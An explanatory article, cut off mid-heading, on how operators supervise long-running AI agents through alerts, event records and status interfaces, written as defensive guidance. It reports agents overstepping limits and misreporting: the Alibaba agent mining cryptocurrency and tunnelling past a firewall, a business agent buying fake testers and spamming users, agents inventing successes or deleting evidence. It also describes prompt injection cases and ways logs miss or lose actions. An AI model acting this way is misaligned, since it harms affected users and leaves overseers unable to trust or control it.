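# How human operators supervise autonomous AI agents: alerts, event records and status interfaces

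## Long-running agents and the three ways operators learn what they do

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling software tools and acting on the results with little human input. Companies use agents to write and test code, handle customer service, analyse business data and carry out research. Some of these agents run for hours or days. The operator, the person or team responsible for the deployment, watches very little of this work directly and relies on other software to follow it: notifications, stored records of what each agent did, and pages or addresses that report an agent's current state. Supervision can fail before anyone makes a bad decision, because the information arrives late or never reaches the right person.

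Agents can also cause damage in more ways than they used to. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that the share of "action" tools, which let agents edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program, called the harness, that acts on what the model writes. Toruk (2026), in *BekchiAI*, built 13 test agents around a loop that is about as simple as possible. On each turn, the model writes a structured instruction that is either a final answer or a tool call, which names a tool and gives the values to run it with. The harness runs any tool the model calls and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The loop ends when the model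 gives a final answer or the run reaches a preset step limit. A tool can be anything the developer connects, such as a calculator, a database, an email account or a shell, which is a text interface through which a program can run almost any command on a computer.

The model reaches the outside world only through the harness, which can log, hold or refuse each action. This makes the harness the natural place to supervise from. However, a single shell command can start a script that opens network connections and changes hundreds of files. A harness that logs tool calls will record the command and its output, but may not record what else the script did.

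A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. After some hours of a long run, the task's history may outgrow that limit, so the harness has to drop or condense the older parts. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agent System Operations*, a survey of how people run and maintain agents, that this can remove early instructions that still matter. For example, a restriction the operator set in the first hour may be missing from the model's input by the tenth.

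### What counts as long-running

"Task length" can mean either how long the agent runs or how long the task would take a skilled person. Capability tests often report the second. For example, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a skilled person two to four hours.

The time an agent runs can differ widely from the time a person would need for the same task. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the model Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Yet in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the median turn (from when the agent starts work until it stops) lasted about 45 seconds, and even the 99.9th percentile had only just passed 45 minutes in January 2026. Those figures are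 almost a year old and cover interactive sessions, in which a user is usually available to answer questions. Running time is the measure that matters for supervision at a distance, and unattended runs can last far longer.

Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a 24-hour run. The company gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a Mac mini, a small iPhone app already in the App Store, some money, an email account and the instruction to grow the business. The agent made 1,129 tool calls, 908 of them shell commands. It bought 50 paid testers for $99.50 to raise the user count, sent the app's users a lot of unwanted email and changed the price six times in the last 12 hours. At one point the web browser used up the computer's memory, the operating system restarted, and progress stopped for three hours. Bottleneck Labs found nothing in the agent's transcript to suggest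 that it had detected the memory problem. Someone reading only the transcript would have learned about the testers and the emails, but could easily have missed why progress stopped.

Other runs last longer and involve many agents. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents worked for 11 days on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic, people's mathematical input was limited to occasional high-level instructions about which parts to do soon.

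### Security events

A security event is a recorded occurrence that may show misuse, compromise or an agent exceeding its permissions. It gives operators a reason to investigate, but it can have an innocent explanation. Even when an agent has broken a security policy or used access it should not have had, the agent itself may not be faulty. Wang and colleagues point out that hostile text or a tampered tool can cause a properly working agent to do these things.

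The most ordinary example is a denied tool call. *RATION* (2026) describes an access-control system in which a monitor intercepts every call the agent proposes before it takes effect. The monitor blocks any call that breaks an explicit rule or uses a tool outside the permitted list, and tells the agent which rule it broke. The attempt is worth recording even though it has done no harm, because one denial may be a wrong guess about permissions, while thirty slightly different attempts on the same file look like a search for a way around the rule.

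Contact with an unapproved host is another. A host is any computer that the agent reaches over a network, and many operators keep a list of the ones they permit. Toruk's platform marks each web access as on or off that list. It also labels an unlisted host as a likely imitation if its name differs from a trusted host's name by only one or two characters.

An agent may also read a credential, such as a password or an access key, that its task does not require. *LivePI* (2026), a test of agents' resistance to attack, includes a rule that matches any access to API keys, access tokens, cloud credentials and similar files. Matching the access is easier than judging whether it is a problem, because reading a cloud key can be routine for an agent that needs it to deploy a website but alarming for one that summarises meeting notes.

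In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in material that the agent will read, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming OpenClaw*, tried this on OpenClaw, an agent that people control through chat messages. Text in a web page that the agent retrieved overrode the user's request. Srikumar and Nguyen mention a more serious case, in which hidden text on a page directed Perplexity's Comet agent to the user's banking site to extract login details. Operators can usually say only that they *suspect* an injection, because the record can contain the hostile text and the odd behaviour that followed, but they have to infer that one caused the other.

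The last example, a change to the agent's own permissions or logs, is the most likely to make the other evidence unreliable. An agent that widens its permissions will trigger fewer denials afterwards, and one that edits its log can remove the record of what it did. This can happen without an attacker. Deng and colleagues show how a basic diagnostic request escalated into unauthorised firewall changes and a complete outage through a series of tool calls that each looked justifiable.

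### Alerts, records and status

News of such an event can reach the operator through three channels, which differ in who starts the exchange.

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter from the company's handbook for engineers who run large services, defines an alert as a notification for a human reader that software pushes to a ticket queue, an email address or a pager. Because the system sends alerts unprompted, the operator can be busy with something else. But someone must decide beforehand what deserves an alert, and people who receive too many stop responding, which is known as alert fatigue.

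Operators learn from an event record only when they query it. The harness and the systems around it record what happened, typically as one row per event with fields such as the time, the agent and the tool. A record can hold far more than anyone would want sent to them, but it doesn't help an operator who has no reason to look.

A status interface reports only an agent's present condition, such as whether it is running, stuck, or isolated after suspicious behaviour. A person or program can poll it by sending requests at regular intervals, or subscribe once and then receive each change. Many systems also use heartbeats, small messages that a machine sends at fixed intervals so that their absence points to a failure. On a screen, a subscription can look much like an alert, but it reports every change of state, including welcome ones, whereas an alert reflects a judgment that somebody should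 attend to something now.

In an incident at Alibaba, engineers learned what an agent was doing first from alerts and then from event records. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on training an agent model named ROME, describes how a cloud firewall raised a burst of severe alerts early one morning about traffic from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach the internal network and some like cryptocurrency mining. The team assumed a break-in or a badly configured network rule, but the violations kept recurring with no clear pattern in time. The engineers then matched the firewall's timestamps against their own system records and the agent's traces, and found that the traffic coincided with episodes when the agent was calling tools and running code. In one case the agent had opened a tunnel from a server to an outside address, which gets around filters on incoming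 traffic. The prompts contained no instructions to do any of this.

The alerts in that case identified servers but didn't show that an agent was involved. The team found the explanation by querying records it had luckily kept. A status page would probably have helped little, since a server mining cryptocurrency is still up and responding to requests.

All three channels are older than AI agents and come from server operations and security monitoring. In a podcast on running large services, a Google engineer said that the owner of a service can check its graphs at any time, but an alert has to arrive while something is going wrong. Security teams developed similar practices for intrusions, and Srikumar and Nguyen note that they had decades to settle what to log and which threats to look for. It is less certain how well these methods suit agents. Wang and colleagues argue that they are not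 enough, because conventional software mostly does what its code specifies, while an agent can also fail through bad reasoning. An agent can do the wrong job all night without producing the errors that a broken web server usually would.

### Preset questions and new ones

Engineers also distinguish monitoring from observability. DORA, a Google research programme on software teams, defines monitoring as watching a system through metrics or logs chosen in advance, and observability as exploring patterns that nobody defined beforehand. Counting the tool calls that the harness denied in the past hour is monitoring. An operator who learns today that a web page carries a prompt injection needs observability to find out which agents opened it last week and whether any of them read a password file afterwards, because no one could have set up that query in advance.

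Whether the question can be answered depends on what the software recorded at the time. According to the *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a project that provides common tools for such records, software is properly prepared when developers don't have to add more recording to investigate a problem. Operators often can't add recording later and rerun an agent to see what went wrong, because a new run of the same task may go differently. Alerts and status checks are mostly forms of monitoring, while observability depends on the event record. The Alibaba engineers' comparison of timestamps is a fair example of observability.

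### In the loop and on the loop

A person is *in the loop* when the agent must wait for approval before each action, and *on the loop* when the agent acts on its own while the person supervises and can intervene. Claude Code requires users to approve each action by default, which puts them in the loop, but many later stop approving each one. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Over a similar span of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%.

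Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a shift from checking every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions is evidence against the simpler explanation that experienced users stop paying attention. However, these users were in interactive sessions, and many presumably had the agent's output on screen. An operator responsible for agents that run overnight does not have that view and can interrupt only after learning something through one of the three channels.

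Approval in advance is still common. Anthropic used its model, Claude, to classify a sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, and judged that 73% had a human in the loop in some way. For the simplest tasks, 87% of calls had some human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex ones, where approving every step becomes less practical. These figures are rough because Claude saw only individual calls, not the customers' wider systems.

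*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), a paper on checking agents while they run, separates observation events, which only report activity, from decision events, which hold an operation back until a check is complete. Approval in advance requires decision events. A person on the loop can work from observation events alone, but will learn about some actions only after they are done. The paper also warns that an event labeled as coming *before* an action can still be purely passive, so a log entry that precedes a harmful command does not prove that anything could have stopped the command.

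### An illustrative fleet

Some problems of supervision are matters of quantity. For example, a company might run 40 agents around the clock, with one operator on shift at any time. If each agent makes 30 tool calls an hour, the fleet makes 1,200 calls an hour and 28,800 a day.

The fleet is hypothetical, and its numbers are not an estimate of what companies typically run, but they are plausible. The agent in the Bottleneck Labs experiment averaged 47 calls an hour. At that rate, 40 agents would make about 45,000 calls a day, and the Fermat project used dozens of agents at once. Even at our fleet's lower rate, a new call comes every three seconds on average. An operator who tried to approve each call in advance would have three seconds to read it, understand its purpose and decide, throughout the shift, so for most of what the fleet does, the operator can only be on the loop.

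## Event records: what is logged and what a query can show

The illustrative fleet makes 28,800 tool calls a day, most of them with nobody watching. If one later turns out to matter, the operator has to reconstruct it from stored records.

### From a tool call to a stored row

One agent in the fleet summarises meeting notes. At 02:14 one night, its model writes an instruction to read a file that holds one of the company's cloud access keys. The harness parses the instruction, gives the call an identifier and a timestamp, and checks it against the operator's rules, which let this agent read anything in its home directory. The harness records the call in one row, opens the file, returns the contents to the model and records the result in a second row. Because the file's path also matches an entry in a list of credential files, the harness adds a third row for the same call to mark a credential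 read.

Harnesses usually send such rows in batches to a central event table. If the connection fails halfway, the harness sends the batch again. BekchiAI, the platform Toruk built, checks each event's identifier so that a repeated delivery does not create duplicates. Rows can also arrive out of order. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, warns that entries in its CloudTrail log files follow no specific order, so readers have to sort them by event time.

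The row for the credential read might look like this:

| Field | Example | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| event_id | e-90412 | The row's own identifier |
| event_time | 02:14:07 | When the event happened |
| agent_id | notes-17 | Which agent acted |
| session_id | s-4021 | Which run of that agent |
| parent_id | e-90411 | The event that led to this one, here the tool call |
| event_type | credential_read | The kind of event |
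| tool | read_file | The tool the agent used |
| target | /home/agent/.aws/credentials | The file, host or account it acted on |
| decision | allowed | What the harness decided before running the call |
| reported_by | harness | Which program wrote the row |

BekchiAI's table is similar. It groups events into sessions, links them in a tree, and stores details specific to each event type in a flexible field. A `session_start` event opens a session and an `outcome` event records its result. An `llm_call` records the model's name, the amount of text it read and wrote, and the delay. A `tool_call` and its `tool_result` record the tool's name, the values the agent supplied, and whether the call succeeded. A `url_access` records the host and whether it was on the approved list. A `plan` lists the tools and addresses the agent intends to use. BekchiAI has no event type for credential reads, so an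 operator would have to search the values in each `tool_call` for suspicious file paths.

A row of the remaining type, `denied`, does not by itself prove that the call never ran. BekchiAI's server creates the row when it receives a report of an action that matches a blocking rule, and the platform can control only an agent that cooperates. Toruk nonetheless describes these rows as an audit of prevented actions. In the sample table, by contrast, the harness fills in the decision before it runs anything.

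BekchiAI's events come from a small library that the developer adds to the agent's own program. With CloudTrail, the cloud service that receives a request records who made it, when, from which network address and with what parameters. A call that an agent kept out of its own log would still appear in CloudTrail. However, one of AWS's sample entries identifies the caller by a role called SecurityTeamRole, and if a person and three agents share such a role, the entry may not show which of them acted. The `reported_by` field is useful because these sources can miss different information.

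### Traces, spans and the problem of several logs

The parent field lets an operator reconstruct a task step by step. Engineers call the linked record of one task a trace, and each timed step within it a span. A span has a start and an end, so one span would combine the separate rows for a tool call and its result.

Fleets often mix software from several vendors, and a query written for one vendor's records will fail on another's if the fields have different names. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines shared names to prevent this. It uses `invoke_agent` for a run of an agent, `execute_tool` for a tool call and `chat` for an exchange with the model. The span, or record, of a run must include the operation's name and the model's provider, and should include the agent and conversation identifiers when the software has them. The software records the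 text of instructions and messages only if somebody turns that option on.

These names can still change. OpenTelemetry gives the conventions the status "Development", and a notice on its website, *Moved*, directs readers to a separate repository for them. That repository had no official release as of 21 August 2026, according to TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor. OpenTelemetry also tells developers of existing software not to change the version of the conventions that their software emits by default. Two agents in one fleet may therefore use different names for the same thing, and a query written for the newer names will skip rows that use the older ones without returning an error.

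Shared names also do not show which rows belong to the same task. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system in which five cooperating agents each write to their own log. Following one request requires joining the logs of every agent it reached. The team notes that passing the trace's identifier from agent to agent would make the request directly traceable.

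In a sample log from Wang and colleagues, a policy agent approves a customer's refund but labels one field `reason`, where the next agent needs `refund_reason_code`. About a third of a second later, the refund request fails because of the missing field. Every line carries the same trace identifier, so a single filter brings up both the failure and its cause.

Without that identifier, the operator would have to match the lines by time. At the illustrative fleet's rate, a ten-second window around the failure would typically contain about three unrelated calls. The clocks on two machines can also easily differ by more than a third of a second. The Alibaba engineers succeeded with timestamps, but they had many episodes to compare.

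The usual remedy is a header in the standard W3C Trace Context format, which travels with each request and carries the identifiers of the trace and the calling span. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial platform that links agents this way. The method works only if every program along the route forwards the header.

### An investigation in SQL

Suppose the company learns that a stranger has used one of its cloud keys. One possible explanation is that a prompt injection led an agent to read the key and send it to a server the agent had never contacted before. The operator therefore looks for sessions in which a credential read was followed within ten minutes by contact with a new host. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, this takes one statement:

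```sql
SELECT r.session_id, r.agent_id, r.target AS credential,
       r.event_time AS read_at,
       c.target AS host, c.event_time AS contact_at
FROM events r
JOIN events c
  ON  c.session_id = r.session_id
  AND c.event_time >  r.event_time
  AND c.event_time <= r.event_time + INTERVAL '10 minutes'
WHERE r.event_type = 'credential_read' AND r.decision = 'allowed'
  AND c.event_type = 'url_access'      AND c.decision = 'allowed'
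  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM events p
    WHERE p.agent_id = c.agent_id
      AND p.event_type = 'url_access' AND p.decision = 'allowed'
      AND p.target = c.target
      AND p.event_time < c.event_time)
ORDER BY r.event_time;
```

The statement uses the event table three times. It pairs each credential read (`r`) with each network contact (`c`) that the same session made in the next ten minutes, and discards the pair if the table holds an earlier contact (`p`) between that agent and that host.

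For the notes agent, the query might return one row showing a credential read at 02:14:07 and a first contact with an unfamiliar file-sharing host at 02:19:40. The operator can then replace that key and block that host without first working out why the agent acted as it did. The session's other rows may help explain why. If the agent opened a shared document at 02:13, that document is the obvious place to look for hostile text.

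The row shows only that two events happened in a certain order, not that the key left the company. Both events can be innocent, and they often are for an agent that deploys websites.

The query also misses an agent that contacts the host before reading the key and again afterwards, because the host is no longer new by the second contact. It misses an agent that waits eleven minutes, or one that posts the key on a site it uses every day. Some agents never need to open a credential file. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a fleet of nine agents at a healthcare technology company, one of which had 12 keys in its shell's start-up file. Programs started from such a shell receive the keys automatically, so the harness may have no credential read to record.

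Some operators cannot run such a query. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) describes an early 2026 audit of Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents. The audit found that users could fetch an agent's logs only by repeatedly requesting the latest entries. The platform kept those entries for a limited, rolling period and offered no search. To investigate last month's events, a user would have needed to copy the logs as they appeared.

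### Actions the harness does not see

If the agent runs a script that contacts the host, the harness may not write a `url_access` row, and the query will return nothing. The operator then needs another source, such as network logs, which may not exist either. The machines in Maiti's fleet did not log outgoing connections until the third version of their setup, dated 9 March 2026, about five weeks after the first.

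More detailed logging inside the harness does not remove the gap left by unlogged routes out of it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes a much fuller record than most harnesses keep, but still counts these routes as an open problem, along with flooding, in which an attacker causes more events than the log can handle.

### Causes far from their effects

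A complete record of an agent's actions may not show what caused them. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an outdated memory entry at step 3, which leads to a visible failure only at step 18. Every step in between may look normal. If the agent stores the bad information and uses it the following week, the cause and the effect are in different sessions, so a query that joins rows by session cannot connect them.

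Shah and Kathrotia tested how much a fuller record helps. Their harness writes a record whenever information moves, for example from a web page into the model's input, from a long history into a summary, or from a session into lasting memory. Each record identifies what went in and what came out, so an investigator can work backwards. They ran 240 multi-step tasks and planted a fault in half of them, such as a summary that dropped one of the user's restrictions. They then tried to find the step that caused each faulty run.

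| Type of record | Faulty runs in which the record led to the right step |
|---|---|
| Spans in the style of OpenTelemetry | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% |
| Full record of information moving | 98.3% |
| Full record without links between pieces of content | 48.3% |

The 98.3% is probably inflated, because the same two people designed the record and chose the faults. The low scores for ordinary logs are easier to believe. On Who&When, a separate collection of failures in multi-agent systems, the best of the first three methods researchers tried found the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases.

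Other failures leave a record that is complete and looks successful. Wang and colleagues describe a medical scheduling agent that cancels a patient's appointment before confirming a new one, and then cannot find another slot. Every call it made returned a success code. In another of their examples, an agent classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it. A query could catch the first mistake, since the rows show the cancellation before any confirmation, but someone has to think to write that query. A person or another model would have to read the receipt to catch the second.

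### What agents report about themselves

Some records contain an agent's own account of its work, such as BekchiAI's `plan` event or any line in which an agent declares a task finished. Steinder and Franke argue that operators cannot rely on these reports as they rely on the status of ordinary software, because agents under pressure sometimes invent successes or delete evidence of failure. An agent can also misreport its work by mistake. Maiti cites a two-week test by outside researchers in which agents reported completing tasks when the state of the system showed they had not.

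Shah and Kathrotia have the harness, not the model, write every record. Even then, text that the agent reads can contaminate the record. They cite an experiment on software that checked where information came from by reading labels in the tools' output. A single planted line made it miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The remedy was to match each result to a call the harness had made and ignore any labels in the output about its origin.

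Self-reports are still worth keeping because a mismatch between what an agent claimed and what the harness recorded is informative. In the sample table, an operator can filter on `reported_by` to exclude the agent's own claims.

### Storage and sampling

Basic event rows take little storage. Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes, so one such record for each of the fleet's 28,800 daily calls would take about 15 megabytes a day, or less than 3 gigabytes over six months. Writing a record typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond. Full prompts, tool output and above all screenshots take much more space. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand steps with full screenshots take hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes. At that rate, if every call in the fleet produced a screenshot, a single day could fill tens of gigabytes.

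Companies often cut the cost by sampling, which means keeping only a fraction of the records. This can badly damage an investigation like the one above. If the system keeps a random 10% of individual rows, the credential read and the contact with the new host each have a one in ten chance of surviving, and the chance that both survive is one in a hundred. Keeping 10% of whole traces is better because the two rows are then kept or discarded together, but nine out of ten incidents would still be lost.

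Sampling also creates false leads. Suppose an agent has contacted an ordinary host in five earlier tasks, and the system keeps a random tenth of traces. The chance that none of the five traces was kept is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and in that case the query would wrongly report the host as new.

A sensible compromise is to keep every credential read, denied call and network contact, and to sample only the bulky content of routine steps. Some systems instead decide whether to keep a span when it begins, before it is clear whether the step will fail or lead to something suspicious. OpenTelemetry lists the details that software should supply for this decision, such as the operation, the model and the server's address.

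Siddharth and colleagues built an agent that recommends which traces to discard and then carries out the policy. In tests, when it went ahead with a policy, it chose the best sampling method in five of nine cases. It is designed to ask the user before applying a policy, which seems wise, because whoever discards traces also determines what evidence remains.

### Sensitive text in the log

To find a prompt injection, an investigator usually needs the text that the agent read. That text may include customers' messages, medical details or passwords, and a log that stores all of it becomes a second copy of the company's most sensitive data. OpenTelemetry leaves prompts out by default, which avoids creating that copy but loses the best evidence about why an agent acted.

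Redacting only the sensitive parts of a record keeps some of the evidence. The software that Naik and colleagues describe replaces text in recognizable formats, such as email addresses, with a placeholder before the records leave the machine. This is simple and fast, but it will miss a secret in an unexpected format.

Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing a keyed hash of identifiers, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the value and a secret key. The same value always produces the same fingerprint, so an operator could see that a customer number one agent read at 02:14 appeared in another agent's message at 02:30, without the log containing the number. An ordinary hash would be weaker, because an intruder could compute the fingerprint of every likely number and look for matches. The full text goes into a separate store that is encrypted or open to few people. Fingerprints do not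 work for screenshots, which somebody has to crop or blur instead.

### Keeping agents from changing the log

All of this assumes that the rows have not changed since the harness wrote them. In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, Ge (2026) examined the source code of OpenClaw, the chat-controlled agent from the previous section. Ge found that OpenClaw keeps its audit log in an ordinary directory, where a compromised agent can overwrite or delete entries.

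Append-only storage accepts new entries but blocks changes to old ones. For production systems, Ge suggests an append-only message queue, with a copy in write-once storage, where files can't be changed or deleted until a set period has passed. The agent's account should have no administrative rights over either.

A hash chain makes tampering detectable. The harness computes each record's fingerprint from the record and the previous fingerprint: hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ), where rₙ is the new record and H is the function that computes fingerprints. If someone edits record 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any that follows. An intruder with full control of the store could recompute the whole chain or cut off the last hundred records, so the operator should regularly save the latest fingerprint somewhere the intruder cannot reach. A chain does not detect a record that was already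 false when the harness accepted it.

Who can change the log matters most when one agent audits others. In the fleet that Maiti describes, an audit agent named Tony can log in to the machines of all nine agents to look for exposed keys, loose file permissions and inconsistent settings. On 11 March 2026 it found four serious problems, including the 12 keys, and fixed them the same day. This access also makes Tony the most valuable target in the fleet. An attacker who took it over could reach every machine and, if Tony could edit its own log, erase the evidence.

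Google's cloud platform records Tony's administrative actions in a log that the agent cannot modify or delete. This protects past entries, but Tony also holds permissions over the audit log configuration, so it might be able to change what the platform records in future. The log covers changes to cloud resources, so a command that Tony runs after logging in to a machine would not normally appear there. Maiti acknowledges that the tension remains and suggests separating the system that scans from the system that makes repairs. The evidence that the arrangement works is also fairly thin. Maiti reports a 90-day deployment, but the dated events run only from 3 February to 11 March 2026.

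### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for agents that count as "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mainly on what the system is for. It includes systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that summarises meeting notes would normally fall outside it.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The article prescribes a short list of fields only for remote biometric identification, and it does not mention append-only storage.

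Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it, to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, particularly on data protection, says otherwise. A platform that discards older entries, as Agentverse did, would not meet that minimum unless somebody exported the logs. Six months may also be too short to explain some failures. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the source of anything in an agent's memory for as long as the memory exists.

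Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it safely, and stay aware of the tendency to trust automated output too much. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

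Vendors have begun to sell software for these duties. Naik and colleagues' platform labels its records with the legal articles they relate to. Naik and colleagues use a loan-approval assistant as their example, and they note that the software cannot establish legal conformity.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of these duties would apply from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI built into certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Operators should therefore check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to them.

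## Health and status interfaces: whether an agent is alive, progressing or quarantined

The event table shows what the notes agent did at 02:14. An operator who starts a shift at 02:30 also needs to know whether each of the fleet's 40 agents is working now. Checking a status interface is quicker than querying the table for each one. The simplest status interfaces come from web hosting and test much less than an operator of agents would want.

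### What a "200 OK" reply establishes

Kubernetes is a widely used system for running programs across many machines. It checks those programs with probes, small tests repeated at fixed intervals. According to Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes*, a liveness probe tests whether a program needs a restart. By default, Kubernetes runs this test every ten seconds, and after three consecutive failures it kills the program and normally restarts it. A readiness probe tests whether the program can accept work, and a failure only stops new requests from reaching it.

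A probe often requests a web address and checks the reply's numerical code. The code 200 means "OK", and any code from 200 to 399 passes. Kubernetes ignores the text of the reply, so a page that reads "database down" passes if it arrives with a 200. A redirect to a different host also passes, and a program with no probe defined counts as healthy. A 200 therefore shows that some code at that address was running and answered within the time limit, which is one second by default.

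A successful health probe is informative for a web server, whose job is to answer requests. An agent's harness can answer a probe in one part of the program while the loop that calls the model is stuck in another. Suppose four agents all return 200. One has spent two hours waiting for a shell command that will never finish, another is waiting for a person to approve a payment, a third has used up its budget for model calls, and the fourth is reorganising the wrong customer's files. The operator should kill the command, answer the approval request, decide whether to pay for more calls, and stop the fourth agent, but the probe doesn't show which agent needs which action. Steinder and Franke note that liveness probes return only a yes or a no, a design inherited from programs with predictable behaviour.

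Kubernetes suggests that readiness probes also test the services a program depends on, so an agent's probe could fail when its model provider is down. But a failed readiness probe only sends new requests elsewhere, which does not help an agent halfway through a ten-hour task. Stricter liveness probes are risky. Kubernetes warns that badly designed ones can restart programs under heavy load and so cause further failures. Restarting an agent could also make it repeat a payment if the harness had not yet saved the result.

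### Heartbeats and timeouts

If a server receives no heartbeat from an agent before a set timeout, it treats the agent as failed, but this is always a guess. Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini (2026) explain in *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?* that a machine that receives no messages cannot distinguish a crashed sender from a slow one. A shorter timeout catches crashes sooner but also wrongly marks more slow agents as failed.

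Suppose each of the 40 agents sends a heartbeat every ten seconds, for a total of 345,600 a day, and the network loses 1% of them at random.

| Timeout | Heartbeats in a row that must go missing | Time to notice a real crash | False alarms across the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 1 | 5–15 seconds | about 3,400 a day |
| 25 seconds | 2 | 15–25 seconds | about 34 a day |
| 35 seconds | 3 | 25–35 seconds | about one every three days |

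Waiting another ten seconds before raising an alarm cuts false alarms a hundredfold. The 1% loss rate is too high for heartbeats sent over ordinary web connections, which resend lost data. But real networks often fail for a stretch at a time, so assuming that losses are random underestimates false alarms.

Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini measured the same trade-off using recorded traffic between machines in Sweden, Poland and Belgium. With ten heartbeats a second and no crashes, the best available method falsely reported failures over 1,200 times as often when it had 100 milliseconds to detect a failure as when it had 500. No method was best under all conditions. In one recording, a machine that had not crashed went silent for 219.7 seconds, which would have set off every timeout in the table.

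Most of that work concerns databases and similar systems, where a tenth of a second can matter. An operator of overnight agents loses little by waiting 35 seconds, or even a few minutes, to learn of a crash. Heartbeats are therefore a low-overhead and fairly reliable way to find dead agents, but they don't distinguish among the four living agents above.

### The Agent Status Protocol

Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, propose a common format for reporting more than whether an agent is alive. Agents send short messages to a status server, which keeps the current state of each agent and passes every change on to dashboards and other software. No standards body has endorsed version 0.1, dated 16 October 2026, and the paper reports no tests in a live deployment.

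The protocol describes an agent along five separate dimensions:

| Dimension | What it describes | Some of its values |
|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle | Whether the agent is running and has work | `idle`, `busy`, `paused`, `unreachable`, `crashed` |
| Health | Whether it can function normally | `healthy`, `rate-limited`, `quota-exhausted`, `stalled` |
| Task | The progress of each piece of work | `working`, `input-required`, `awaiting-approval`, `completed` |
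| Floor | Its turn to speak in a conversation among agents | `requesting-floor`, `has-floor` |
| Governance | Restrictions on it | `normal`, `sandboxed`, `under-review`, `quarantined` |

Because the dimensions are separate, the agent that needs a payment approved can appear as `busy`, `healthy` and `awaiting-approval` at once, and the agent without a budget can appear as `quota-exhausted`. The agent working in the wrong customer's files would still appear as `busy`, `healthy` and `working`.

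An agent first sends a `register` message with its identifier and its heartbeat interval, which can be from one second to five minutes. Each `heartbeat` can carry the agent's lifecycle, its health and a short code for its current activity, such as `model-call`. A `state_change` message reports a change from one value to another, with an optional reason. Two other messages cover conversation turns and clean shutdowns.

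Section 7 of the draft requires the server to mark an agent `unreachable` and notify the dashboards if it receives nothing from the agent for 2.5 times the agent's declared heartbeat interval. For a ten-second interval, the limit is 25 seconds, as shown in the earlier table. The server should keep displaying the agent's last known task but mark it as stale. Any new message from the agent ends the `unreachable` state, so a false alarm caused by two lost heartbeats would usually clear within seconds.

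The same section deals with agents that keep sending heartbeats after their work has stopped, which can happen when a separate part of the program sends the heartbeats. To detect this, the agent keeps a progress counter, `progressSeq`, and increases it each time it completes a step such as a model call or a tool call. The agent also declares how long it can reasonably go without progress. Suppose the notes agent declares five minutes, and its counter reaches 1,742 at 03:00 and stays there. Its heartbeats keep arriving every ten seconds, but at 03:05 the server marks it `stalled`. The rule applies only if the agent has a task in the state `working` or `retrying`, so an agent waiting for approval is not marked `stalled`.

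Either rule would probably have revealed the three-hour stoppage in the Bottleneck Labs experiment within minutes. But stall detection is optional in the draft, and the right limit depends on the work, since generating images can take far longer than generating text. Gosmar and colleagues also recommend sending heartbeats from the agent's main loop, so that they stop if the loop is blocked. In a simple harness that waits for each model reply, a two-minute reply would look like a crash unless the developer chose a longer interval.

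The progress counter also doesn't show when an agent is stuck in a loop, because the agent completes a model call on every pass and the counter keeps rising. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that nothing reliably ends, and confirmed 68 in 47 projects. The protocol supports a maximum duration for each task, after which the server may mark the task `timed-out`. That would eventually catch a loop if someone had set a sensible limit.

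### Who may set a state

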